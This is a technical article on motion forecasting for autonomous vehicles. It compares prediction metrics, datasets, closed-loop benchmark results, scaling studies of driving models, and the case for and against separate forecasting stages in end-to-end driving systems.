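If 1% of the people who stand at a kerb step out, a car that stops for all of them makes 99 needless stops for each useful one. Sudden stops also endanger the people behind. Suppose a driver is following the ego vehicle at the same 13.4 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a crash, the driver needs a gap of 22 m if the ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², but only 7 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible for the crash, but people could still be hurt. Needless braking has also led to recalls of automated cars.

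Excessive caution also blocks traffic, and the freezing robot problem is the extreme case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed. In most societies, that car would end up waiting while traffic built up behind it. The researchers add that excessive caution confuses human drivers.

Simulation tests in *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of the size of the trade-off between avoiding collisions and driving smoothly and quickly. When the learned planner's rule-based check looked eight seconds ahead instead of four, its collision score improved from 98.2 to 98.7 out of 100. But comfort fell from 92.7 to 89.0 and progress from 99.6 to 98.4, because the car braked earlier for conflicts that were distant and often hypothetical.

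### When the forecast is wrong

Robotaxi companies add a separate layer that can overrule the planner. Waymo describes its checking layer as AI-based, so it is partly learned. Zoox's independent collision checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a planned path is safe or it should intervene, according to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own account reprinted by CleanTechnica.

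Separate perception matters because a checker that relied on the main system's list of objects would approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list. Suppose the main system fails in one of every 10,000 difficult situations and the checker misses one in 100 of those failures. If their errors are independent, both fail in one of every million difficult situations. But if fog or a dirty sensor affects both, and the checker misses half of the main system's failures, both fail in one of every 20,000. Waymo's description does not mention separate perception for its layer.

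Even a perfect emergency layer cannot stop the car in time if someone steps out within its stopping distance, so the planner still has to slow the car early.

Companies test these emergencies separately because they are rare in ordinary driving. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes scenarios in which another road user causes a conflict that requires urgent evasive action. Zoox acknowledges that its main measure, the estimated number of miles per collision, injury or death, is not enough for such cases, so it also requires its cars to do at least as well as a normal human driver in a set of simulated emergencies. Zoox does not publish the figure its fleet currently reaches (The Next Web, 2026).

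Researchers have also added safety filters to learned planners. One type, called a control barrier function, measures how far the car is from an unsafe state, h, and changes the planned motion whenever h would shrink too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 1 per second, the car may close a 10 m margin at up to 10 m/s, but a 2 m margin at only 2 m/s. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) tests such a filter on all 68 scenes where the unfiltered planner collides in one benchmark set. These tests can show whether the filter prevents those collisions. The paper also uses the standard sets of scenes, which better show whether the filter causes new problems.

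### Closed-loop comparisons

In a closed-loop test, the planner drives and the scene changes in response. Several recent tests use nuPlan, which starts each simulation from a recorded scene and runs it for 15 seconds. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The table gives Zhong and colleagues' results from simulations in which the traffic reacts to the car.

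| Planner | Standard scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 75.3 | 61.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| CoPlanner (learned) | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| CoPlanner with rules | 93.1 | 78.6 |

The PDM-Closed planner tests a small set of speeds and lane positions against constant-velocity forecasts. It easily beats both learned planners when they run without rules. Both learned planners score at least 14 points higher with an added module that adjusts and rescores their paths.

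CoPlanner uses a form of contingency planning. It generates up to three candidate paths for the next four seconds, extends each into three possible futures, and chooses the path with the best average score. If none of the candidates passes its safety check, the car makes an emergency stop. With the rules in place, contingency scoring raised the overall score from 92.95 to 93.13, mostly through comfort and larger time margins. The collision score rose from 98.21 to 98.26, a difference of less than one scene out of 1,118.

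Averaging also weakens the main benefit of contingency planning. A path that scores 100 in two futures but crashes and scores zero in the third averages 67, which beats a path that scores 60 in all three. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that CoPlanner does not account for how likely each future is.

Whether the learned CoPlanner outperforms Diffusion Planner depends on which version of Diffusion Planner it is compared with. CoPlanner scored 79.0 on the standard scenes, while a Diffusion Planner retrained on the CoPlanner paper's selection of data scored 75.3. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists 82.8 for Diffusion Planner in the same test.

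## How are predictors tested, and do better scores mean safer driving?

Most published tests of predictors are open-loop, meaning that software compares each forecast with a recording of what the road user did next, and the forecast cannot change the scene. Researchers rank predictors by these tests because they need few resources and are repeatable. But a predictor can move up the rankings without making the car safer, and some changes that prevent collisions barely affect the scores.

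### The three main datasets

| | Waymo Open Motion | Argoverse 2 | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 103,354 segments of 20 s | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s | About 50,000 scenarios from 850 scenes |
| Total driving time | 574 hours | 763 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Cities | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| History and horizon | 1 s and 8 s | 5 s and 6 s | 2 s and 6 s |
| Positions per second | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Road users scored | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Five moving types | Vehicles |

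The segment count comes from *Motion*, Waymo's official page for the dataset, and the nuScenes scenario count comes from *SHARP*. Most of the other figures come from *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a new dataset and compares the main ones.

Wilson and colleagues searched their recordings for crowded scenes and unusual movements because "much of driving is boring". They list nuScenes as having no such search. Ettinger and colleagues built Waymo's dataset by searching a far larger store of recordings for events such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. They then cut each 20-second segment into 9.1-second windows. In the standard test, a predictor forecasts up to eight road users per window. The interactive test uses pairs of road users. In its validation scenes, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles,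 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist.

Each Argoverse 2 scenario has one main road user, whom the sensors must have detected for all 11 seconds. A child who comes out from behind a van halfway through cannot be the main road user, so the main scores barely measure how well a predictor forecasts the paths of people who have just appeared.

The tracks are also cleaner than those a car uses. Ettinger and colleagues made theirs with an offline labelling system that had no time limit and could use later sensor data to correct earlier positions. In their tests, it was about as accurate as human labellers and clearly better than the kind of detector and tracker that runs in a car. Forecast errors are therefore likely to be larger on the road than in published results, as the Tartu test with live sensor data suggests.

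### Distance errors and misses

The most common scores measure distance. With K predicted paths ŷₖ and an actual path y over T time steps,

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖₜ − yₜ‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖ŷₖ_T − y_T‖

minADE is the average error along the closest path, and minFDE is the error at the end of the closest path. Most benchmarks allow six paths. Both scores ignore the other five, even if the predictor considered one of those far more likely.

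More paths therefore improve the score almost automatically. When Ettinger and colleagues let one predictor output more and more paths, its minADE kept falling. But a score that accounts for confidence stopped improving after three paths for three- and five-second forecasts, and after six paths for eight-second forecasts.

The miss rate is how often none of the predicted paths ends close enough to the road user's actual position, and it depends on the limit that a benchmark sets. Argoverse 2 allows 2 m in any direction. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, which sets out the rules of its main benchmark, uses separate limits along and across the road user's heading, because being in the wrong lane is a different mistake from being a little late. These limits also depend on the road user's initial speed, and are half as large below 1.4 m/s, about walking pace, as above 11 m/s. The miss rate doesn't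 distinguish a miss by 3 m from one by 30 m.

### Scores that use the predicted probabilities

Argoverse 2 ranks predictors by Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty for giving the closest path a low probability p:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Suppose an oncoming car turns left across the autonomous vehicle's lane. One of Predictor A's paths matches the turn exactly but has a probability of 2%. Predictor B's closest path ends 0.8 m from the car's actual position and has a probability of 90%.

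| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE | 0 | 0.8 |
| Miss at 2 m? | No | No |
| Penalty, (1 − p)² | 0.98² = 0.96 | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| Brier-minFDE | 0.96 | 0.81 |

A scores better on minFDE, the two have the same miss rate, and B scores better on Brier-minFDE. B is much more useful to the planner because A assigns 98% of its probability to paths the car did not take.

The penalty cannot exceed 1, so Brier-minFDE is a weak test of how predictors handle rare events. If A had given the turn a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%, its score would have worsened by less than 0.04, although a planner might ignore a 0.1% risk entirely. Negative log-likelihood has no such limit. Published descriptions of the Brier-minFDE penalty also differ. *SHARP* bases it on the probability of the best-fitting path, as here, while *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes p as the highest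 probability given to any path. Under that definition, predictor A could be confident about the wrong path and still avoid most of the penalty.

Waymo ranks predictors by soft mAP, a form of mean average precision. The software sorts road users into eight groups by the shape of their actual path, such as straight, left turn or U-turn. Within each group, it lists the predicted paths from most to least confident and marks which ones match the actual path, using the same limits as for misses. At each point in the list, precision is the share of paths so far that match, and recall is the share of road users matched so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The final score is the mean of the groups' average precisions, so U-turns count as much as driving straight, even though they are rarer.

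Suppose a group contains two cars. For the first car, the predictor assigns a probability of 80% to a path that misses and 20% to one that matches. For the second, it assigns 60% and 40% to two paths that both match. Ranked by probability, the four paths are a miss, a match, a duplicate match and a match. Soft mAP ignores the duplicate, so two of the three remaining paths are right and the average precision is 0.67. Ordinary mAP counts the duplicate as an error, which lowers the result to 0.50. If the predictor swapped the two probabilities for the first car, both scores would rise to 1, but minADE, minFDE and the miss rate would stay the same because the paths would not change.

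Waymo also reports an overlap rate, the share of road users whose highest-confidence predicted path runs into another road user at any time. A low rate means the top forecasts are physically plausible. It does not show that the ego vehicle would avoid a collision, because that vehicle makes no decisions in this test. The collision rate in a closed-loop test measures collision avoidance more directly by counting how often the ego vehicle hits something.

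### The leading results in 2026

Waymo is not holding formal competitions in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to its leaderboards, according to its *Challenges* page. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) reports the best published results on Waymo's main test. The table compares them with the results of earlier predictors, leaving out any that used lidar or extra training data.

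| Predictor | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModeSeq | 0.449 | 12.4% | 1.08 m |
| IMPACT | 0.472 | 11.4% | 1.15 m |
| IMPACT, several models combined | 0.480 | 10.9% | 1.13 m |
| DONUT-NLL, paths chosen for coverage | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL, paths chosen for distance | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

The last two rows show results for the same trained network. Its soft mAP is either the best or the worst in the table, depending only on how the software chooses six paths from its forecast.

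This is possible because the scores reward different choices. Suppose a predictor may give only two paths for an oncoming car. The car has an 80% chance of continuing along the road and ending up anywhere from 20 m to 60 m ahead, and a 20% chance of turning across the ego vehicle's lane into a driveway 30 m ahead and 15 m to the car's left.

| Where the two paths end | Expected minFDE | Expected miss rate at 2 m |
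|---|---|---|
| Both on the road, at 30 m and 50 m | 7.0 m | 84% |
| One on the road at 40 m, one in the driveway | 7.9 m | 72% |

A predictor tuned for minFDE would leave out the turn, which is the one future in which the car crosses the ego vehicle's path.

Knoche and colleagues argue that researchers have been tuning predictors to either minFDE or soft mAP, so a better score may not mean a better forecast. They use negative log-likelihood to train the network to give high probability to what happened, and choose the six paths afterwards. To choose them, the software samples many possible endpoints from the forecast. For minFDE, it positions six points to minimize the average distance from a sampled endpoint to the nearest point. For soft mAP, it picks the endpoint that would match the most samples, sets those samples aside and repeats.

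The method also tests whether a forecast's probabilities are realistic. If they are, choosing the paths that the forecast rates best should improve the real score. The endpoint error of MTR, the query-based predictor from 2022, fell from 1.24 m to 1.06 m, but QCNet's error rose sharply. Knoche and colleagues attribute this rise to how QCNet describes uncertainty. It aligns the spread of its forecast with the road user's last recorded heading, which is the wrong direction once the road user has turned a corner.

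All these results are from Waymo's data, and early trials on Argoverse 2 suggested that the network overfits on that dataset. Choosing the paths also takes extra computation, and Knoche and colleagues designed this step for benchmarks, not for use in a car. A planner that can use the whole forecast doesn't need the six paths that would score best.

The leading predictors on Argoverse 2 have very similar scores. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) lists Brier-minFDE scores of 1.79 for DONUT (2025, the basis for DONUT-NLL), 1.83 for MoCAR and 1.84 for DeMo (2024). QCNet scored 1.91 in 2023. These are all single models, not combinations of several. On the benchmark's joint-forecast test, *IMR* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.06 over the previous best, QCNeXt.

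Such small differences may not carry over to other data. MoCAR and DeMo both have a minFDE of 1.17 m on Argoverse 2. When Xu and colleagues ran them on the original Argoverse dataset without retraining, MoCAR's error was 1.24 m and DeMo's was 2.03 m, even though its forecasts cover only three seconds. The older dataset has less history and no recorded speeds or headings, so the researchers had to derive those from positions. DeMo may be more sensitive to these changes.

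### What an average hides

Wilson and colleagues wanted Argoverse 2 to encourage predictors that are safe in rare events, rather than just good on "easy miles". But the benchmark still ranks predictors by an average over cases, most of which are fairly easy.

Xu and colleagues separated out the 3,007 validation cases in which the road user's heading changed by at least 45°. These are about 12% of the validation set, based on the size given in *HiMAP* (2026).

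| Predictor | Miss rate, sharp turns | Miss rate, other cases | Miss rate, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 36% | 13% | 16% |
| DONUT | 31% | 12% | 14% |
| MoCAR | 28% | 12% | 13% |

DONUT misses nearly a third of sharp turns, but its overall miss rate is close to its rate for the easier cases. Sharp turns also often cross another road user's path.

Rarer events have almost no effect on the average error. Suppose one in 1,000 road users in a test set is a driver who runs a red light, and an old predictor misplaces each of these drivers by 1 m while a new one misplaces them by 20 m. The larger errors add 1.9 cm to the new predictor's average. If it is 3 cm more accurate on average for all other road users, it will still rank higher.

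Soft mAP reduces this problem for rare path shapes, because it gives each group of shapes equal weight. It doesn't help with the red-light runner, whose path is straight. Researchers could report results separately for such events, but they would need enough recordings, and even a search through hundreds of hours of driving finds few near-crashes.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the car

Distance scores also treat all errors of the same size alike. A 1 m error in the predicted path of a parked car pulling out on the far side of the road doesn't change what the ego vehicle does. But if a predictor has a pedestrian stopping on the kerb and she actually stops 1 m further on, in the lane, the ego vehicle may not brake.

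Planning-aware metrics give more weight to errors that change what the car does. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, describe several. One of them, planning KL divergence (PKL), runs the planner twice, once with what really happened and once with the software's output, and compares the results. Its developers designed it for detection, but the same calculation works for forecasts:

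PKL = Σ_a q(a) log(q(a)/r(a))

Here q(a) is the probability that the planner chooses action a when given the true future, and r(a) is the probability that it chooses a when given the forecast. Suppose the planner would brake with 95% probability given the true future. A forecast that lowers this probability to 90% has a PKL of 0.02, while one that lowers it to 10% has a PKL of 1.99. Both forecasts could have the same minFDE.

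Control-aware prediction objectives (CAPO), from 2022, apply the idea to training. They use attention weights to find the road users the ego vehicle reacts to most strongly, and count errors about those road users more heavily. A related method from the same year adds a training penalty for each path the planner might take, so the network learns which errors affect the choice of path.

These metrics depend on the planner. If a planner ignores cyclists behind the car, the metric won't penalize a forecast that misses one, even if a better planner would have used that information. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) compares forecasts on Argoverse 2 by the decisions they lead to. To keep the test fair, it has the planner choose an action from the forecast alone and uses the recorded future only to judge that choice.

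But the recorded future remains fixed, even if other drivers would have reacted to the planner's choice.

### When the forecast changes the scene

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a kerb. One predictor forecasts that she will cross, so the car slows, and she sees this and crosses. Another forecasts that she will wait, so the car keeps going, and she waits. Each forecast comes true partly because the car acted on it. A recording contains only one of these outcomes, so an open-loop test marks one of the predictors wrong.

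Tran and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the "dynamics gap", their term for the difference between recorded scenes and those a predictor encounters when it helps to drive. They trained ten predictors on nearly 60,000 scenarios from SUMMIT, a traffic simulator with real-world maps. They then used eight of them for driving in the simulator, as the other two were too slow. The eight ranged from constant velocity to networks that use a map, such as LaneGCN. Each predictor supplied forecasts to two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO picks a speed that avoids collisions if every forecast is exactly right, while DESPOT uses the POMDP approach described earlier to plan for uncertain intentions. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment.

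The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. Collisions were too rare with the DESPOT planner to compare the predictors, so safety meant keeping at least 1 m from other road users.

Higher open-loop accuracy, measured on recorded data, did not go with better driving for either planner Tran and colleagues tested. With RVO, the average error had no significant relationship with the driving score. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to have higher driving scores, although Tran and colleagues do not think the larger errors caused the better driving. When they measured each predictor's error during the driving tests, larger errors went with lower driving scores for both planners.

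They conclude that the dynamics gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT. These percentages measure how far the correlation moved towards perfect agreement when the errors came from live driving, so the percentages for different factors need not add up to 100%. For RVO, scoring the closest of several predicted paths instead of a single path closed 70% of the mismatch without any live driving. The dynamics gap was the largest factor they tested for both planners, but only by a small margin for RVO.

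Driving scores also depended on how fast the software ran. The table shows scores with DESPOT, first in real time and then with the simulation slowed to a thirtieth of normal speed to give the software more time to plan.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.779 |
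| Basic LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, the constant-velocity predictor led to the best driving, because the DESPOT planner calls the predictor many times for each decision and a slow predictor leaves less time to search. Even when the planner had extra time, the two networks that use maps did not lead to better driving than the simplest methods.

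The study doesn't show that a robotaxi should use constant velocity, because it tested few predictors, all of them now old, and its simulation had perfect sensors and road users who may be easier to forecast than real ones. But accuracy still conflicts with speed. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, Xu and colleagues measured 127 ms per scene for DONUT, the leader on Argoverse 2, compared with 67 ms for MoCAR and 36 ms for QCNet. DONUT's lead over QCNet would be worth less in a car that receives new sensor data every 100 ms.

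### Path error and the ego vehicle's own driving

Researchers have made a similar comparison for systems that output the ego vehicle's own path. The results show how well different kinds of open-loop score match closed-loop driving, but they are only indirect evidence about predictors because the scores do not measure forecasts of other road users.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to the car. Its driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

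Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. If a smaller distance from the human driver's path meant better driving, the correlation between path error and driving score would be close to −1. For seven systems, they report −0.36, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 43% of the time. The seven pairs of results in their table give about −0.14. Neither value shows a reliable link between path error and driving score.

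Path error alone can be a very poor test. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work in which a small network achieved leading nuScenes results on path error using only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, with no information about other road users.

NAVSIM, the other benchmark in the comparison, takes the car's planned path for the next four seconds and simulates the car following it, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

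NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

The score measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault (NC) and stays on the road (DAC). It also rewards a safe time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A crash that is the car's fault reduces the whole score to zero, however close the path was to the human driver's.

For eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, which is strong for a test that needs no reacting traffic. But the systems differed in their sensors, network sizes and training data, and the same system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

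A high driving score doesn't necessarily mean safe driving, either. Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated best with the driving score, at 0.83. Collision avoidance correlated at only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the version of the rules used for these results reports slow driving separately. Something else may therefore have lowered SafeDrive's score.

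In NAVSIM, other road users still do not react to the car. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle keeps to its recorded path, so the test cannot show the hard braking or swerving that might result. The test also stops after four seconds, before small errors have had time to build up.

### Training in a closed loop

Errors build up partly for the same reason as in MotionLM. The network learns from recorded positions but has to continue from the positions it predicted. If its last forecast put the car 30 cm too far left, the scene differs slightly from anything in the recordings, and the next error may be larger.

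In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) train a network to recover from its own mistakes. The network predicts the ego vehicle's path, not the paths of other road users. It first forecasts six seconds from a recorded scene. A simulator then moves the ego vehicle two seconds along one of the predicted paths, and the network makes a new forecast from there. Training corrects that forecast towards the path the human driver took. In the simulation, about half of the other road users react to the ego vehicle, and the rest repeat their recorded movements.

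The researchers used nuScenes and drone recordings of a busy intersection in Frankfurt to compare this with ordinary training. In each run, the car drove for six seconds and made a new forecast at fixed intervals. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car collided.

| Time between forecasts | nuScenes, ordinary | nuScenes, closed-loop | Frankfurt, ordinary | Frankfurt, closed-loop |
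|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (one forecast) | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2 s | 2.49 | 2.18 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
| 1 s | 2.74 | 2.00 | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.10 | 14.04 | 5.81 |

Closed-loop training cut collisions by 27% on nuScenes and 79% in Frankfurt when the network made a new forecast every second. The two kinds of training gave almost the same result when the network made only one forecast, because it never had to start from its own errors. An open-loop test also makes one forecast per scene, so it would have missed nearly all of the benefit. Measuring the cars' average distance from the human driver's path during the drive would not have revealed the benefit either, since on nuScenes it was the same with both kinds of training.

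The ordinary network in Frankfurt collided ten times as often when it made a new forecast every half second as when it made one forecast for the whole drive, even though updating more often should help a car respond to others. Closed-loop training reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. A real car updates its forecasts about every tenth of a second, a shorter interval than any in the test.

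These collision rates do not apply directly to real roads. The car always followed the path predicted with the highest confidence, with no planner to reject a dangerous one. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, so a car behind could hit the test car when a real driver would have braked. Yadav and Meisen chose to replay recorded movements so that the results would not depend on how well simulated drivers behaved.

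Training with road users that react did help. On nuScenes, with a new forecast every second, the collision rate was 2.24% when all the others repeated their recorded movements, 2.10% when all of them reacted, and 2.00% with the mixture. The simulated drivers tended to become passive over several seconds, while the recorded ones stayed assertive. A predictor of other road users would depend even more on such simulated behaviour, because it has to learn their reactions.

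## Do larger models or end-to-end driving replace the separate predictor?

Larger models and more data make forecasts more accurate, but the car still has to anticipate what others will do. Some developers now train one network to turn sensor data directly into the car's path, a design called end-to-end driving. Such a network can still output forecasts of other road users, or it can leave them implicit, so that engineers cannot read them. In 2026, Waymo, Zoox and Motional described systems that forecast other road users explicitly, while Tesla argued against a separate prediction stage.

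### Waymo's scaling study

Language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested whether the same is true of driving models. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as in the company's public motion dataset. In each training example, the model received five seconds of history and had to forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users, which could include the ego vehicle.

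The model closely follows MotionLM, so it forecasts motion as a series of tokens, two per second for each road user and 176 per example. The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood of these tokens. The researchers trained 84 networks, each with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (learned values). They used seven levels of computing power, the highest more than 100 times the lowest.

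At each level, they estimated the model size with the lowest loss. These lowest losses fit a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

C is the total computing power used in training, b is negative, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. Suppose L∞ is 1.0, the loss is 1.5, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fifth of the remaining difference. The loss then falls to 1.40, 1.32 and 1.26, so each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by less.

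Some of L∞ may come from unpredictability in what people do, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limits of their study contribute more. Successive examples last 16 seconds and start 1.5 seconds apart, so they share about 90% of their content. The model also received only tracks, a map and traffic lights, not raw sensor data.

The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples to C^0.44, where C is the computing power used for training. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 4.3 times as large and train on 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers describe this as growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the data, referring to the ratio of the two exponents, but their error margins allow a ratio from about 1.1 to 1.9. The best models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power,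 possibly because most driving is routine and a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. Their smaller size makes them easier to run in a car.

To test the models' driving, the researchers briefly retrained each one to plan the ego vehicle's path along a given route. In each 30-second simulation, some road users repeated their recorded movements, while the rest could react to the car. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths and the software chose one, favoring paths that were close to the others on average and made more progress. Models trained with more computing power failed fewer simulations, and the improvement followed a curve similar to the loss curve.

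Tran and colleagues found that better open-loop accuracy did not go with better driving, but they compared very different kinds of predictor, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues scaled up a single design. The definition of failure also makes open-loop accuracy and simulated driving results more likely to improve together. A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A model that imitates people more closely will tend to do better on progress even if it is no better at avoiding collisions. The published totals don't count collisions separately, so they don't show how much safer the larger models were.

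Extra computing power can also improve predictions while the car is driving. The researchers drew between 8 and 1,024 sampled futures from each of three models, then reduced them to six paths. More samples lowered distance errors and improved mean average precision, so a small model with many samples could match a larger one with few. The gains shrank as the number of samples grew, and beyond a certain point a larger model gave better results for the same computing power.

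Models trained only on other road users' paths also predicted the ego vehicle's path reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of Waymo's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

### What an average loss cannot show

A larger model could get worse at forecasting a rare pedestrian movement while its average loss continued to fall. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb without warning in one of every 10,000 scenes, and a single token represents the step. If a model gives this token a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the loss for that token rises by 4.6. But 10,000 scenes contain 1.76 million tokens, so the average loss rises by only 0.0000026.

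Drawing more samples wouldn't necessarily help, because even 1,024 of them will probably miss a step that the model considers almost impossible.

The choice of training data may matter more for such events. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving and found significant gains from including a larger share of rare scenarios.

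### Scaling with public data

In their 2025 study of language-model components, Wang and colleagues trained a similar token-based model on Waymo's public dataset. They enlarged the training set eightfold with altered copies of the recordings, but larger models soon stopped improving on new scenes.

| Parameters | Loss on training data | Loss on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 1.54 | 1.52 |
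| 3.7 million | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| 5.3 million | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| 11.6 million | 1.37 | 1.49 |

The largest model fits its training data best but does slightly worse on new scenes than the two middle-sized models, a sign of overfitting. Waymo's largest model had ten times as many parameters. The two studies are consistent, since larger models need more data, but they suggest that researchers with only public data can't benefit as much from larger models.

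Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One method, A2C, cut the collision rate from 12.4% to 7.5%, but the average error of the path closest to the recording rose from 1.32 m to 2.01 m because the model concentrated on cautious behaviour. That caution may be acceptable for the ego vehicle's path, but a predictor trained this way would underestimate how often other people do dangerous things. Another method, GRPO, limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. It cut the collision rate to 9.3% and raised the error to only 1.46 m.

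Generating extra futures and choosing the safest cut the share of vehicles that left the road from 15.3% to 5.2%, but lowered the collision rate only to 11.5%. It also increased the time needed to generate a set of 32 futures from 0.69 s to 7.62 s on a desktop graphics card, which is far too slow for use in a car.

### How end-to-end driving works

When engineers train the stages of a driving system separately, the detector learns to match labelled objects and the predictor learns to match recorded paths. If the planner then makes a poor decision, the other stages learn nothing from it. End-to-end training instead adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the ego vehicle's path. In general form, its loss is

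L = L_path + λL_forecast + μL_detect

where the three terms measure errors in the ego vehicle's path, in the forecasts of other road users and in detection. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two matter.

If λ is greater than zero, the network has to output forecasts. The best-known early example is UniAD, a 2023 research system whose stages for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning pass learned features to one another and train together. If λ is zero, the network does not output forecasts, although it may still need to anticipate other people's movements to choose a good path.

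In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, gives an example of such anticipation. His video shows a car skidding towards a barrier ahead of a Tesla. The Tesla starts to slow while the other car is still moving out of its path, before that car hits the barrier and bounces back. A constant-velocity forecast would have predicted that the car would keep moving out of the way. But the video does not show whether the network forecast the rebound or had learned to slow down whenever a car ahead skids.

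### Should forecasts be separate?

The main argument for end-to-end training is that fixed interfaces between stages discard information. Suppose half the pedestrians at a kerb are watching the traffic, and 5% of them step out, while the other half are looking at their phones, and 40% of them step out. If the detector passes on only a box and a speed for each person, the predictor can do no better than give everyone a probability of 22.5%. A jointly trained network can learn to pass on the visual details that distinguish the two groups. Waymo's scaling study offers some support, because Baniodeh and colleagues list the limited data from the perception system as a possible cause of the remaining loss.

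Elluswamy adds that errors in one stage should affect how the other stages behave, but that these errors are hard to express as probabilities in practice. He also argues that programmers cannot write down all the value judgements that driving involves, such as whether to drive through a large puddle blocking the lane or briefly use the oncoming lane.

However, he acknowledges that end-to-end networks are hard to train. In his example, the network must turn about two billion input tokens from cameras and other sources into two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. It could mistakenly learn to brake when tree branches move. Training it to produce forecasts as well would give it much more to learn from.

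Explicit forecasts have the advantage that people and other software can check them. Engineers can compare them with recordings without driving the car, and after a crash they can find out whether the car predicted that the pedestrian would cross. NHTSA asked Waymo for this information after the Santa Monica collision. A network with implicit forecasts has no predicted paths to give investigators. Waymo says explicit representations of objects and road features also let it check the car's decisions during a drive, run simulations efficiently and grade the results.

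A model whose parts are trained together can still output explicit forecasts. Waymo trains the parts of its model jointly and passes learned features between them, and the model also outputs objects and forecasts. Tesla's network has extra outputs, such as vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which Elluswamy says engineers use to trace the cause of a bad decision.

These outputs are useful only if they affect the car's decision. A network could correctly forecast that a pedestrian will cross and still plan a path through her if the part that produces the path relies on other features. A separate safety layer could catch that contradiction by comparing the path with the forecast, but it would need its own information about the scene to catch a path that fits a wrong forecast.

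### Experiments that add or remove forecasting

Several recent experiments suggest that forecasting helps, but the measured gains are small or the comparisons are indirect.

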